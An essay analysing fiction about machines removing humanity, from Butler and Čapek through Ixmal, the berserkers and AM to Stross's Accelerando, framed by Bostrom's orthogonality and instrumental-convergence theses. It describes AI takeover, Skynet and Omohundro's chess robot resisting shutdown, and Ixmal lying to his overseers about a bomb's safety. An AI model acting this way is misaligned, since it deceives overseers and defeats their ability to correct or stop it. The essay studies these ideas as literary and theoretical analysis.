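# Fiction in which a superintelligent AI removes humanity from Earth

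## Malice and indifference in stories of machines replacing humanity

Stories in which machines take the Earth from humanity go back to the nineteenth century, and in the best known of them the machines hate people or are at war with them. In a smaller body of fiction, the machine is pursuing some other goal and gives little or no weight to biological life. These stories range from magazine fiction of the 1960s to the takeover scenarios that writers on AI risk published in the 2020s. The machine is usually a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, so the human characters seldom get to bargain and seldom fight for long.

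Removal here means any outcome in which humanity no longer lives on Earth as biological people, a broader category than extinction. Killing is the most common form. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then sends robots to hunt the survivors. Eviction is rarer. In the animated comedy *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a phone assistant called PAL orders an army of household robots to round up everyone on the planet and load them into pods for launch into space. A third form is conversion. In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, an AI persuades people to become uploads, minds copied from the brain and run on a computer, and their bodies do not survive the copying. Readers disagree about whether humanity has died in this story, but it no longer lives on Earth in biological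 form.

### Four attitudes to living things

How an AI removes humanity is a poor guide to its motive. PAL's plan seems the gentlest of the three, but she is the only one with a grudge. Her maker has just announced on stage that his new robots make her obsolete, and she wants people gone because of how they treat the devices that serve them. Her motive is close to malice, which means wanting people to suffer or die for its own sake. The pure case is AM, the computer that keeps five people alive to torture them in Harlan Ellison's 1967 story.

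Skynet is less clearly malicious than its reputation suggests. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains only that the network came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. In *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators panic when they find that it has become self-aware and try to shut it down, and Skynet responds by launching nuclear missiles. It does not need anyone to suffer in either account. It acts out of something like fear of being switched off, and it targets everyone because people anywhere might do so.

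In *The Matrix* (1999), machines grow people in pods and draw energy from their bodies, while a simulated world keeps the sleepers quiet. The machines began doing this after human armies blacked out the sky to cut them off from solar power. Their attitude is indifference, meaning that they give the welfare or survival of living things no weight of its own, for or against. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, complicates this reading because he calls humanity a disease and cannot bear its smell, but the farm would run just as well without his hatred. The film does not strictly show humanity's removal from Earth, since the machines keep people alive there for their energy.

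A machine may also care a great deal about something, even something that people prize, without valuing biology. The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* wants people to have satisfying lives and sees no reason why they need bodies for that. Unlike Skynet's victims, these people gain something, so "victims" may be the wrong word for them.

In practice these attitudes overlap, and the easiest way to distinguish them is to ask what would make the machine stop. A malicious machine would continue even after people were no longer dangerous or useful to it. Skynet, as *Terminator 2* describes it, might have left its operators alone if they had been unable to shut it down. An indifferent machine would not respond to appeals about human suffering, but it might well spare people who were neither in its way nor worth harvesting. With the fourth kind, people could at least argue about whether it had drawn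 the boundary in the right place.

### Final goals and instrumental goals

Much of the later fiction relies on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves a final one. For someone who works overtime to pay for fishing trips, fishing is a final goal and working overtime is an instrumental one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the theory its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which proposes that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and final goals can be pictured as two axes at right angles, with nearly every point on the graph representing a possible agent. A car's route planner, for example, can find the quickest way to a hospital or to a bank the driver means to rob, and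 a better planner is better at both. Bostrom's own examples are an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip example has long been used in fiction and games.

Bostrom's thesis covers intelligence only in the sense of skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether a fully rational being would also have to grasp moral truths, if there are any, but an AI could plan superbly without grasping them. He admits a few exceptions. A very dim system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't establish which ones engineers will build, though Bostrom thought the sand-counting AI would be easier to make than anything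 with human-like values.

Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. He illustrates it with tax returns. Hardly anyone cares about filing them for its own sake, but people with very different goals all do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with nearly any plan. He lists five such means for an advanced AI: staying in existence, keeping its present final goals, improving its own thinking, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

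The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) had already reached much the same conclusion, arguing that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers were very careful. A robot that is off plays no chess, so shutdown is among the worst outcomes by its own standard. More computing power means better chess, and as *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds, so does money, which can pay for chess books and tutors. The robot would also protect its goal, because it would stop playing chess if it were rewritten to pursue something else. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro summed up the result as "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". By 2016 he had reduced the argument about shutdown to a single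 sentence, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

The word "sociopath" is vivid but slightly inaccurate, because the robot doesn't need a personality, damaged or otherwise. Bostrom had a similar objection to Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might sometimes restrain. An AI can protect itself without valuing survival for its own sake, just as people file taxes without valuing the paperwork for its own sake. Skynet's missile launch therefore doesn't show that it was afraid. A machine with no feelings and a job it couldn't do while switched off would have had the same reason to launch. Being unplugged might even have mattered less to it if it could copy itself, since Bostrom observes that for such software, preserving its goals matters more than keeping any particular machine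 running.

Together, the two theses give an indifferent machine in a story a reason to remove humanity. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have no goal except calculating digits of pi. Under instrumental convergence, it would still seek unlimited matter and energy, as well as safety from anyone who might interfere. "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources", Bostrom writes in a footnote. He does not say that such a machine must attack. It might cooperate with people while that yielded more digits, and turn on them once it expected more digits without them. Both theses have critics, but a novelist can use them without proving that they hold for real machines.

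To explain why so many machines on screen hate us, Bostrom borrows an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Pulp magazine covers used to show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a creature that evolved separately from humans would share the artist's taste in women. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without considering who was looking. A writer who assumes that any powerful mind would resent its makers makes much the same mistake. Another explanation is more practical: a villain with a grudge is easier to write and gives the hero someone to talk to.

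### Butler, Wells and Čapek

The idea of the indifferent machine is older than the computer, and its earliest notable version is surprisingly kind. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. It appeared as a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves through usefulness to people, as animals evolve through natural selection, and concluded that we were building our own successors. He gave them no hostile motive. They would feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and their minds would be "in a state of perpetual calm".

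Under these serene rulers, people become livestock or pets. In Butler's letter, humanity stands to the machine as the horse and the dog stand to humanity, and is probably better off for it. He reasons that machines will look after people as a farmer looks after his cattle, because they need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build more of them. In later terms, his machines value people instrumentally. Butler recognized that this arrangement would last only until machines could reproduce without us, and he noted that they were already helping to make other machines. He closes by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, though it is hard to say how serious he is.

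The Press later called the letter the most notable of Butler's contributions and traced its ideas into *Erewhon* (1872), his satirical novel about an isolated country. The Erewhonians took the letter's advice centuries before the story opens. A scholar persuaded them that machines might one day develop consciousness, as animals had, and that it was safer to stop them early, so they destroyed everything invented in the preceding 271 years. The scholar feared that machines would evolve because humans found them convenient. As in the letter, this process does not require a machine to wish anyone harm at any stage.

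Much fiction about AI has taken its idea of a superior mind from the first page of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), which describes the Martian invaders as "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic". The Martians are living creatures, and they invade for practical reasons. Mars is cooling, so they need a warmer planet, and Earth also offers food, since they live on the blood of other animals. They bear humanity no more ill will than a person bears a rabbit. The narrator compares the invasion to what humans did to the bison, the dodo and the Tasmanians, whom European settlers nearly wiped out within fifty years. Later he wonders whether the Martians descend from beings like us whose brains grew at the expense of their bodies, and whether a brain without a body would keep any of the feelings that make people sympathetic. His speculation is about biology, but it applies almost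 unchanged to a computer.

Karel Čapek wrote the play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and within three years it had opened in Prague and New York and given English the word "robot". A factory grows his robots from a chemical substitute for living matter, not from metal, and leaves out whatever does not help with work, such as happiness or playing the piano. In the English version (Čapek, 1923), humanity is in trouble before any rebellion begins. Robots do all the labour, people have become superfluous, and the newspapers report week after week without a birth. Scientists see the end coming, but the shareholders refuse to make fewer robots and governments want more of them as soldiers.

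Čapek's play gives several motives for the robots' revolt, and they are hard to reconcile. Dr Gall, the physiologist who secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable and more human, says that they hate everything human. Busman, who manages the company's money, blames their numbers, since the robots were bound to become stronger one day and customer demand had set how many the factory made. Radius, their leader, wants "to be master over people". When the last man alive asks why the robots did it, Radius tells him to read history, where slaughter and domination are what human beings do. None of this is indifference, because the robots kill as people do and learned it from them. Čapek was writing about people. When George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of the play in London, he replied that men had interested him much more than robots.

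Yet the order to exterminate humanity also resembles the later stories, because the robots are to continue the work their makers built them for after those makers are dead. In Čapek's play, the factory's manager reads aloud the robots' manifesto, which is an order to kill every man and woman, save the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work. The robots spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. A year later they have dug a billion tons of coal, nine million spindles are running day and night, and there is no room left for what they produce. When Alquist asks whom it is all for, they say it is for future generations. But there will be none, because the robots are sterile and the formula for making them burned before the last attack. Eight million robots have died that year, and the rest have at most twenty years to live.

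Čapek spares the robots. Two of the newer kind, Primus and Helena, can laugh and weep, and when Alquist threatens to dissect one of them, each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist sends them out into the empty world and calls them Adam and Eve.

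## Three machines of the 1960s: Ixmal, the berserkers and AM

Čapek's robots needed an army to wipe out humanity, but in the American science fiction magazines of the 1960s a single computer could do it, because people had already given it a part in their wars. Three of these machines appeared within five years: Ixmal, which generals consult about a new bomb; the berserkers, warships that are still operating after their war has ended; and AM, which runs World War III. All three are hostile to living things, though the berserkers feel nothing about them.

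### Ixmal's two lies

*After Ixmal* (Sutton, 1962) takes the machine's point of view and looks back seven hundred million years to the end of humanity. *Amazing Stories* ran it in the October issue, and the Cuban missile crisis happened that same month.

Ixmal is a computer in a heavily armoured cube on top of a mass of rock. His builders tell him that the fate of the world has become too big for people to decide and that he is their last chance. They teach him everything they know, until he rates their intelligence at roughly zero, though he stays fond of the man who first switched him on. Then a group of scientists and generals asks him how likely a planned thermonuclear weapon is to set off a chain reaction. (Physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried about something similar before the first atomic test.) Ixmal sees at once that it would. Before he answers, an inner voice tells him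 that this is his chance to rule the world. He isn't sure what the world is, but he likes the idea of ruling it. He looks up Caesar, Genghis Khan and Napoleon, finds them unimpressive, and works out that his walls will protect him. After two or three seconds, he tells the man he is fond of that no chain reaction is possible.

Several days later the man returns with a general and the president, and they give Ixmal the same data again. Ixmal wonders whether they suspect him. Psychband, a separate part of his mind that acts as a sort of resident psychiatrist, assures him that they trust him completely and distrust only one another. So he lies again. People set off the weapon they have built because Ixmal has told them twice that it is safe. The Earth blazes for a few seconds, and nobody is left. The automatic summary in Project Gutenberg's *After Ixmal* says humanity disappears "mysteriously",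 although the story gives this cause.

Ixmal's motive is pride. He wants to be greater than Napoleon, and giving a false answer about a bomb is the quickest way. It had bothered him that humans, whom he considered dim, could get answers out of him just by asking, but he bears them no real grudge. He also doesn't fear them or have any use for the matter in their bodies, so none of the attitudes that separate Skynet from PAL or the machines of *The Matrix* fits him well.

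The inner voice congratulates Ixmal on surpassing Alexander, but when he sends his senses out over London, Moscow and New York, he finds ash and briefly panics at being alone. For centuries afterwards he remembers the face of the man he was fond of, puzzled and hurt, and wishes that it would at least look hateful. He has killed everyone whose opinion of him could have mattered, and he still measures himself against dead emperors because his memory holds nobody else to compare himself with.

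Then he gets bored. He sleeps for ages at a time and keeps only one small part of himself awake to count the years, which Psychband considers necessary for his sanity. Sixty-two mountain ranges rise and wear away. When a living cell appears in brackish water, he is excited because he senses in it the same force that was in his makers. Psychband warns him that it is dangerous, and Ixmal replies that he will decide that. Much later, Psychband wants him to destroy the dinosaurs before life gets too big. Ixmal calls them mindless, and when Psychband points out that people also came from the mire, he answers that people are dust.

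Psychband's advice is what we would expect from a careful machine under Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Life has already produced one species that could build a rival mind and might produce another, and killing a cell is easier than fighting a civilization. Ixmal ignores the advice because he is too vain to take slime seriously as a threat.

Ixmal takes Zale-3, a second machine mind, seriously. He detects it somewhere in the solar system after nearly seven hundred million years, and he resents its claim to rule a planet as he does. He tells it that he rules the universe. Psychband diagnoses his dislike as emotion with little reason behind it, but recommends destroying the rival anyway. The two machines spend ages learning to move matter by thought so that they can throw bombs at each other, and Ixmal builds his from a formula that a human scientist left behind. Shortly before the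 launch, a robin's song infuriates him and he kills the bird. The warheads pass each other in space and destroy both machines. Creatures that walk upright, which evolved while Ixmal was busy, now live around the crater where he stood, and one of them stays after dark to look at the stars.

Ixmal's pride first made him want subjects and later made him resent an equal, and he could never satisfy it alone. The new people exist because of that pride, since a humbler machine would have sterilized the sea.

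### The berserkers' standing order

Fred Saberhagen's berserkers are machines without vanity. The first appeared in *If* magazine in January 1963, in a story that SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* lists as "Fortress Ship" and that Saberhagen later renamed "Without a Thought". The opening line, reprinted in the collection *Of Berserkers, Swords and Vampires*, describes a vast fortress with no life aboard, "set by its long-dead masters to destroy anything that lived". A pilot outwits the fortress with the help of a chimp and a game of checkers. Saberhagen improvised the machine because his plot needed an enemy, but he kept using the idea, and SF Encyclopedia's *Saberhagen, Fred* follows the series from that story to *Rogue Berserker* in 2005.

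The berserkers' long-dead masters are the Builders, an alien people who made them to win a war against another species while humans were still in the Stone Age. The berserkers won the war and soon afterwards exterminated the Builders too. Either the Builders never exempted themselves from the order to destroy all life, or they did and a malfunction erased the exemption. The story's moral depends on which happened, because the Builders gave a flawed order in the first case and were unlucky with their equipment in the second. In both cases, the machines still have the order and nobody alive can cancel it. Walter M. Miller Jr. had used a smaller version of this idea in "I Made You" (1954), where a war machine on the Moon kills anyone who comes within range, including people on its own side.

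Like Čapek's robots, the berserkers keep working for masters who are dead, but they kill, while the robots do fairly harmless work with coal and spindles. Kirkus Reviews' *Berserker's Star* describes the berserkers as self-aware machines, smarter than people, that roam the universe in huge battlecraft. They sometimes build smaller machines for work at close range. The reference publisher EBSCO says these range from imitation horseshoe crabs to androids dressed in preserved human skin.

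A berserker appears to feel nothing, but it is not indifferent to life, because it treats any living thing as a reason to attack. The SF Encyclopedia calls the machines "implacably life-hating", which is fair if "hating" refers to what they do. Imagine a planet with nothing on it but moss. A berserker would cross space to destroy the moss. A machine built to calculate digits of pi might take the planet apart for its metals or might never go there, but the moss would not affect the decision, because life is at most an obstacle or a supply of atoms to such a machine.

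Berserkers have no feelings, but they are closer to malice than to indifference because the death of living things is their final goal. They don't torture anyone for pleasure, though, and a painless death would fulfill their order just as well.

A berserker will negotiate, and what it asks for shows what it values. In one of the later stories, which Baen publishes, a scientist named Sabel holds a damaged berserker captive and wants information from its memory. He studies an astronomical object called the Radiant, and berserkers occupied a fortress there for several hundred years, so the captive may have recorded what he needs. He has a cage of small laboratory animals ready in the next room. The machine asks what lives it is "offered to destroy" in return. Repairs or freedom would seem more useful to a machine that wants to kill as much as possible, but perhaps it knows that it won't get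 them. It is willing to discuss terms for a cage of animals, which would have been no use to the pi machine.

The same calculation explains why berserkers sometimes spare people. In Saberhagen's second story, *Goodlife* (1963), they keep alive human collaborators, called "goodlife", who serve the machines in order to live a little longer. Goodlife help to destroy other living things, so a berserker that killed them at once would kill less overall. Berserkers value them for their usefulness, as Butler's machines valued their human mechanics. But Butler's people could hope to remain useful indefinitely, whereas berserkers intend to kill goodlife too, and will get to them sooner the better they do their job.

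In a later novel, *Berserker Kill*, a berserker ship takes prisoners and steals a research station that holds a billion frozen human zygotes, which colonists had meant to raise on other worlds. Publishers Weekly's review notes that the theft mystifies the people it robbed. Berserkers are under orders to destroy life, so a machine that carries off a billion potential lives intact has either found a use for them or malfunctioned.

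According to EBSCO, the berserkers act with no regard for their own survival, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which resisted being switched off. There are many berserkers, all with the same order, so losing one matters little if it kills enough in the process. Bostrom had made a similar point about software that can copy itself. The berserkers value their own existence only as a means of killing everyone else. Saberhagen also shows that a berserker's target depends little on its engineering, since a later machine in the series, Qwib-qwib, is a berserker that hunts other berserkers.

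The berserker hypothesis, named after these machines, holds that we hear nothing from other civilizations because self-copying probes have destroyed them. In *The Great Silence* (1983), the astronomer David Brin judged it compatible with all the known facts. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that even slow-spreading probes would very likely have reached and destroyed us already.

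### AM and its five prisoners

Harlan Ellison's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967) appeared in the March issue of *If* and won a Hugo Award the following year. In the story, the Cold War becomes a world war too complicated for people to manage, so China, Russia and the United States each build an underground computer to run their side. The three machines spread until they honeycomb the planet. One day they wake up, link themselves into a single mind and feed in "all the killing data" until everybody is dead except five people. The mind calls itself AM, which once stood for Allied Mastercomputer and now means "I am", as in "I think, therefore I am".

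When the story opens, AM has kept its five prisoners alive inside itself for a hundred and nine years without letting them age. It has turned Benny, a brilliant professor, into something like a chimpanzee, and it blinds him when he tries to climb out. It starves all five for months, sends them on a long march to a store of canned food and gives them nothing to open the cans with. It also laughs at them. At one point it enters the mind of Ted, the narrator, and shows him a speech in neon letters on a steel pillar. In the speech, AM says it has 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that if the word "hate" were engraved on every tiny fraction of that length, it would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans at that instant.

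Ted now understands why AM hates humanity: "We had allowed him to think, but to do nothing with it". AM is an enormous mind that cannot go anywhere, belong anywhere or make anything of its intelligence. It killed humanity in a rage over this but remained just as trapped. It kept five people to punish because, in Ted's words, they were "all he had to do with his forever time". Punishing them will never use up its hatred and will keep it "reminded, amused, proficient at hating man".

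The main problem for critics is how far to believe Ted. Diane Andrews Henningfeld (2002), in an essay on the story, compares him with Edgar Allan Poe's mad narrators. Ted insists that AM has never touched his mind, and moments later he says that the other four are all against him. Henningfeld asks what evidence there is that the five survivors exist, since everything might be happening in Ted's head. That is possible, but AM would then be imaginary too, and there would be no machine to interpret.

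A narrower doubt does more damage. Gorrister, another prisoner, tells the history of AM as a bedtime story to calm Benny, and Ted adds that none of them knows why AM saved five people, or why these five. The explanation reaches Ted only after AM has been inside his head. It may be a confession, or it may be something that AM wanted him to think. AM's hatred doesn't depend on the answer, because a century of ingenious cruelty is good evidence for it. The cause of the hatred does depend on it, and the case for confinement rests largely on what AM let one prisoner understand. (The choice of these particular people stays unexplained. SF Encyclopedia's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* reports that a 1995 video game, which Ellison co-designed, makes it the central question.)

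Ted himself offers a second cause, an innate loathing that all machines feel for the soft creatures who built them. Darren Harris-Fain (1991), in *Created in the Image of God*, doubts this, since ordinary machines show no sign of hating anyone, and suspects that Ted is describing his own hatred of humanity. That seems right, because if every machine hated its makers from the start, AM's confinement would not explain its hatred. Harris-Fain also compared the printed versions and found that Ellison later revised the line about thinking and doing nothing to give AM a creativity it cannot use. The revision makes confinement the stronger candidate, because AM now suffers from frustrated creativity as well as from having nothing to do.

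AM has a strong sense of injury and wants revenge, so a lack of values doesn't explain its rage. *Short Stories for Students*, the study guide that carries Henningfeld's essay, gives a more common explanation, which is that people gave their computers the ability to reason without any ethics or values, and that this lack produced a machine full of rage. But a machine with no values would have no reason to build a hurricane bird under the North Pole to frighten five hungry people. If it lacked ethics but had some other goal, it might have killed everyone and gone on to something else.

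*The Pain of Thinking at Light Speed* argues that AM suffers because it thinks almost infinitely fast but can act only at the speed of ordinary matter, and that it tortures people to make them feel something similar. The ending gives this idea some support, because AM slows Ted's sense of time until he needs ten months to say "now". The essay goes too far when it treats AM as free from the limits of copper wire and classical physics. AM boasts of the exact length of its circuits, and light would take about thirty-five minutes to travel that far. AM cannot leave, but it is seldom slow to act, and it cuts off Benny's escape almost as soon as he starts climbing.

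Joann P. Cobb, in a 1983 essay that the study guide summarizes, contrasts the computer's abstract language with the physical experience of its prisoners. Her evidence is the strips of indecipherable computer code that interrupt the story in later printings. The magazine version has none. Even in later editions AM doesn't depend on them, since it announces itself to the prisoners as smells, including rotting orchids, sour milk and chalk dust, and Ted receives the hate speech partly as the taste of bad pork. Cobb's reading of the story as a warning about handing over human purposes to machines is better supported. Near the end Ted says that people made AM because they had spent their time badly and must have known unconsciously that it could do better.

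Harris-Fain suggests that AM may both love and hate its captives, since it keeps them alive and sometimes gives them pleasure. The evidence of pleasure is mostly Ted's claim that Ellen, the only woman, enjoys her position among four men, and that claim is one of his least trustworthy. Keeping them alive is part of the punishment. Still, AM is certainly attached to them, as the ending shows. In the ice caverns the starving Benny starts to eat Gorrister's face, and Ted realizes that AM can prevent death but cannot reverse it. He kills Benny and Gorrister with spears of ice, Ellen kills Nimdok, and Ted kills Ellen. Furious, AM turns Ted into a soft, mouthless lump that cannot harm itself, and deliberately leaves his mind intact.

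### What each machine needs from the living

AM needs people more than they need anything from it, because it can't create new ones and has no other occupation. The murder of four prisoners therefore takes away most of what it had. Ted can't escape from AM, injure it or offer it anything in exchange for mercy, but he can still deprive it of what he calls its toys. A machine calculating pi would have lost nothing when the prisoners died, so nobody could have defeated it this way, even briefly.

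A berserker would never have kept Ted alive unless he agreed to help with the killing. Its purpose is to destroy all life, and it would be finished once it had killed the last cell in the universe. AM dreads killing everyone, which is why it left five people alive. Ixmal wiped out humanity on Earth in a few seconds and then had nobody to admire him. In Sutton's story and in Ellison's, the machine discovers too late that it wanted living people, whether to look down on, as Ixmal did, or to keep within reach, as AM does.

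An indifferent machine in Ixmal's place might have told the generals the same lie, because people could switch it off and without them it could use the whole planet. But it would not have seen a face afterwards or needed a psychiatrist to explain it. When the first cell appeared in the brackish water, the machine would have considered only whether the cell's descendants could ever interfere with its work. Given a few hundred million years they could, so it would have destroyed the cell, and no upright creature would have evolved again to look at the stars.

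A machine that cared only about pi would have had no reason to speak to the five survivors, and would have killed them along with the billions who died in the war. That would have been a mercy, since Ted spends the last pages of the story helping the other four die. AM keeps them alive so that they can hear how much it hates them. It puts a pillar with neon letters in Ted's mind to tell him about its hatred and its miles of circuits.

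## Charles Stross's Accelerando and Singularity Sky

In *Accelerando*, by the British writer Charles Stross, people lose the Earth although no single machine decides to take it from them. Ixmal and AM, by contrast, chose to kill humanity, and the berserkers are still carrying out an order. *Asimov's Science Fiction* ran the book as nine stories between June 2001 and December 2004, and Ace published the novel in July 2005. It follows one family through the twenty-first century and beyond, with occasional mock news bulletins on the state of the solar system. The LessWrong post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* puts many of these bulletins in a row, and read together they describe people being priced out of their own planet.

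In *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), the idea of taking planets apart comes from a human, Manfred Macx, who gives away inventions and lives on the gratitude of the people he makes rich. In an Amsterdam bar, Manfred complains that NASA wants to send "canned primates" to Mars. He considers the planet dumb mass and would rather turn it into computronium, matter rebuilt to do as much computing as possible. He wants to build a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of tiny computers around the sun, with each shell running on the waste heat of the one inside it. "Dismantle the moon! Dismantle Mars!" he says, and expects it to take at least twenty or thirty years. By bedtime, so many admirers have taken up his call that his computerized glasses are stuttering.

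Manfred's former fiancée Pamela, who works for the American tax authorities, thinks his plan is unrealistic and asks who will support the pensioners in the meantime. Manfred means well and wants the computronium to process "our thoughts". The machines that later carry out his plan still make computronium, but no longer specifically to process human thoughts.

### Companies with nobody in them

Three years later Manfred has more than sixteen thousand companies and no employees. Each company has three other companies as directors and is a director of three more. Manfred explains this to a divorce lawyer who has called looking for a human to sue. The lawyer's firm responds with automated lawsuits, so hardly anything in the dispute except the marriage needs a person. The lawsuits arrive every sixteen seconds, a rate that would saturate every American court within a week, and they include complaints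 of age discrimination at companies that employ nobody.

Manfred built the companies to replace the market by calculating where resources should go, as Soviet planners tried to do by hand. (Bayesian Investor (2005) points out a mistake that spoils a joke here but doesn't affect the plot. Manfred looks forward to "screams from the Chicago School" when he solves the calculation problem, but the Austrian School made the problem famous by arguing that planners could not do without market prices.) He offers the system to Gianni Vittoria, an Italian ex-minister and Marxist economist, who admires it but turns it down. Gianni is glad that the companies need no people, but he says that if they start directing what people do, Manfred will have enslaved those people to an abstract machine.

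Manfred answers that the market is an abstract machine too, and a bad one. He says humans will be "obsolete as economic units" in a couple of decades anyway, and he only wants to make everybody rich before then. He doesn't say what would stop somebody else from taking that wealth afterwards.

In the fourth chapter of *Accelerando*, Manfred's daughter Amber wants to get away from her mother, Pamela. Manfred's new partner sends her the papers for a firm in Yemen that exists only to hold slaves. If Amber sells herself to it, the firm becomes responsible for her and Pamela loses control. The firm belongs to a trust fund that Amber will control when she grows up, so she will eventually control the company that owns her. Two chapters later, companies have become self-aware and need no humans as owners or property. The narrator calls them "fast-moving corporate carnivores" and blames them for humanity's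 loss of dominance. By this point a consortium of energy brokers has broken up Mercury.

### Babies against chips

Stross tracks how much thinking people and machines do, measuring both brains and chips in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The first two rows below compare the processing power added to the world each day, and the last two compare totals. The final column and the human total in the bottom row are calculated from his figures.

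| Chapter | People | Machines | Machine thinking relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 births a day | 250,000 circuit boards, each about a tenth of a brain | Half |
| 2 | 45,000 births a day, 10²³ MIPS | 30 million chips a day, 10²³ MIPS | Equal |
| 4 | Nearly 9 billion people, 10²⁸ MIPS | 10¹⁵ processors, 10³³ MIPS | 100,000 times |
| 5, last bulletin | About 10 billion people, 10²⁸ MIPS | Shells around the sun, 10⁴² MIPS | 100 trillion times |

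In the first chapter of *Accelerando*, the narrator expects new machines to overtake newborns in total processing power within fourteen months. In the second chapter, set three years later, they still need another ten months, so the forecast has slipped by about 32 months. Thirty million chips equal 45,000 newborns, so each chip only has to match about one 670th of a child, and factories can double their output while births are falling.

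About 360,000 babies were born each day when Stross was writing, eight times the number he gives. Correcting this would delay the machines by only three and a half years, because the number of chips in the novel doubles every fourteen months and an eightfold increase takes three doublings. His estimate of a brain's computing power is even less reliable, since the second chapter's figure is about twenty million times the minimum in the first. The estimate stays roughly constant after that, and the comparison between people and machines is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

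The narrator estimates that the planets weigh about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, or 2 × 10³⁰ grams. He puts the critical threshold at one MIPS per gram, or 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS in all. Everyone alive in the fourth chapter supplies about half of one percent of that, so people could never have reached the threshold by themselves. Machines would have to double their output about every eight months to reach it in the ten or eleven years he allows. The fourth chapter gives a doubling time of twenty million seconds, slightly less than eight months.

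At a thousand MIPS per gram, early in the fifth chapter, growth stalls. Nearly all the matter in the solar system is still locked up inside planets, and more thinking now requires taking the planets apart. Once that has begun, the shells reach 10⁴² MIPS with only a thousandth of the planetary mass, enough for a billion civilizations like the one before it. (The fourth chapter's total of 10³³ times a billion gives the same figure.)

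A commenter on the LessWrong post contrasts this with Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which explorers activate a malign program in an ancient archive, and it makes itself superintelligent and kills them. Vinge's disaster depends on one algorithm, whereas Stross's depends on the amount of hardware, so nobody could have prevented it by leaving a particular program alone.

### How the planets go

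By the seventh chapter, capitalism has collapsed and been replaced by a set of resource-allocation algorithms called Economics 2.0. A bulletin for newcomers to the human settlements on Saturn explains that nobody can fully participate in Economics 2.0 "without dehumanizing cognitive surgery". The system seems to be a more developed form of Manfred's network of companies, though the bulletin doesn't connect them. The settlements forbid founding limited companies, and the bulletin's entry on this ban cross-references the singularity, the novel's term for the point beyond which nobody can sensibly extrapolate progress. The bulletin lists signing a contract with an Economics 2.0 entity as legal but stupid, alongside giving your bank details to the son of a Nigerian minister.

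Saturn's settlers get food, housing, clothes and monster trucks for free. The guide describes their society as richer than any the newcomer has heard of, but a poverty-stricken backwater compared with its neighbours. People in *Accelerando* can have nearly anything except a say over the matter they live on, whereas most worries about automation are about people losing their wages and being unable to buy what they need. They have no say because the minds around the sun can do far more with that matter. The narrator remarks that people of flesh make "notoriously poor use" of the silicon and rare elements on Earth.

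In *Accelerando*, machines dismantle the planets to build shells of computers, starting with Mercury and then Venus. By the seventh chapter, Mars and the Moon are largely dismantled too, while Earth survives "like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". In the eighth chapter, the shells darken Earth's sky and plants die for lack of light. Most people with bodies still live on Earth, but the machines may soon recycle it to fill a gap in their shells. Space elevators around the equator lift refugees into orbit for the trip to the outer system, where people argue about how far and how fast to flee.

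Earth is the largest piece of building material that the machines can use quickly. It makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, which they can dismantle in decades. It has only about 0.3 percent of the mass of all the planets, but most of the rest is in Jupiter, and lifting Jupiter's material into orbit would take centuries even with the sun's entire output. By the ninth chapter Earth is gone, and a branch of humanity has settled around a brown dwarf, a body too small to shine as a star. Eviction and conversion have removed more people than killing has, although the starvation of the plants would have been enough to empty the planet.

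### The Vile Offspring and the dead

People call the minds around the sun the Vile Offspring. They are the latest generation of posthumans, and the narrator says they are less openly hostile than earlier ones but much more alien. Nobody knows whether they are conscious. One bulletin calls the reader "little tapeworm" and compares a person listening to the Offspring to a worm in somebody's gut. The worm has about a thousand neurons and cannot follow its host's conversation, and the host may produce antibodies against it without giving it a thought. If the comparison holds, the Offspring could drive humanity from the inner solar system without any of them considering whether to do so.

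In *Accelerando*, the Vile Offspring are interested in the dead and try to reconstruct them. They choose a well-documented historical person, collect what he left behind and work out his genome from living relatives. From these they calculate a mind that could have produced the documents, and run it through a simulated life. They then transmit the result to Saturn, where charities give the newcomer a body and an explanatory leaflet. According to the leaflet, his memory of dying is a fabrication, "this is the first time you have ever been alive", and he has no claim to the original's property. It also instructs fictional characters to report to the city at once.

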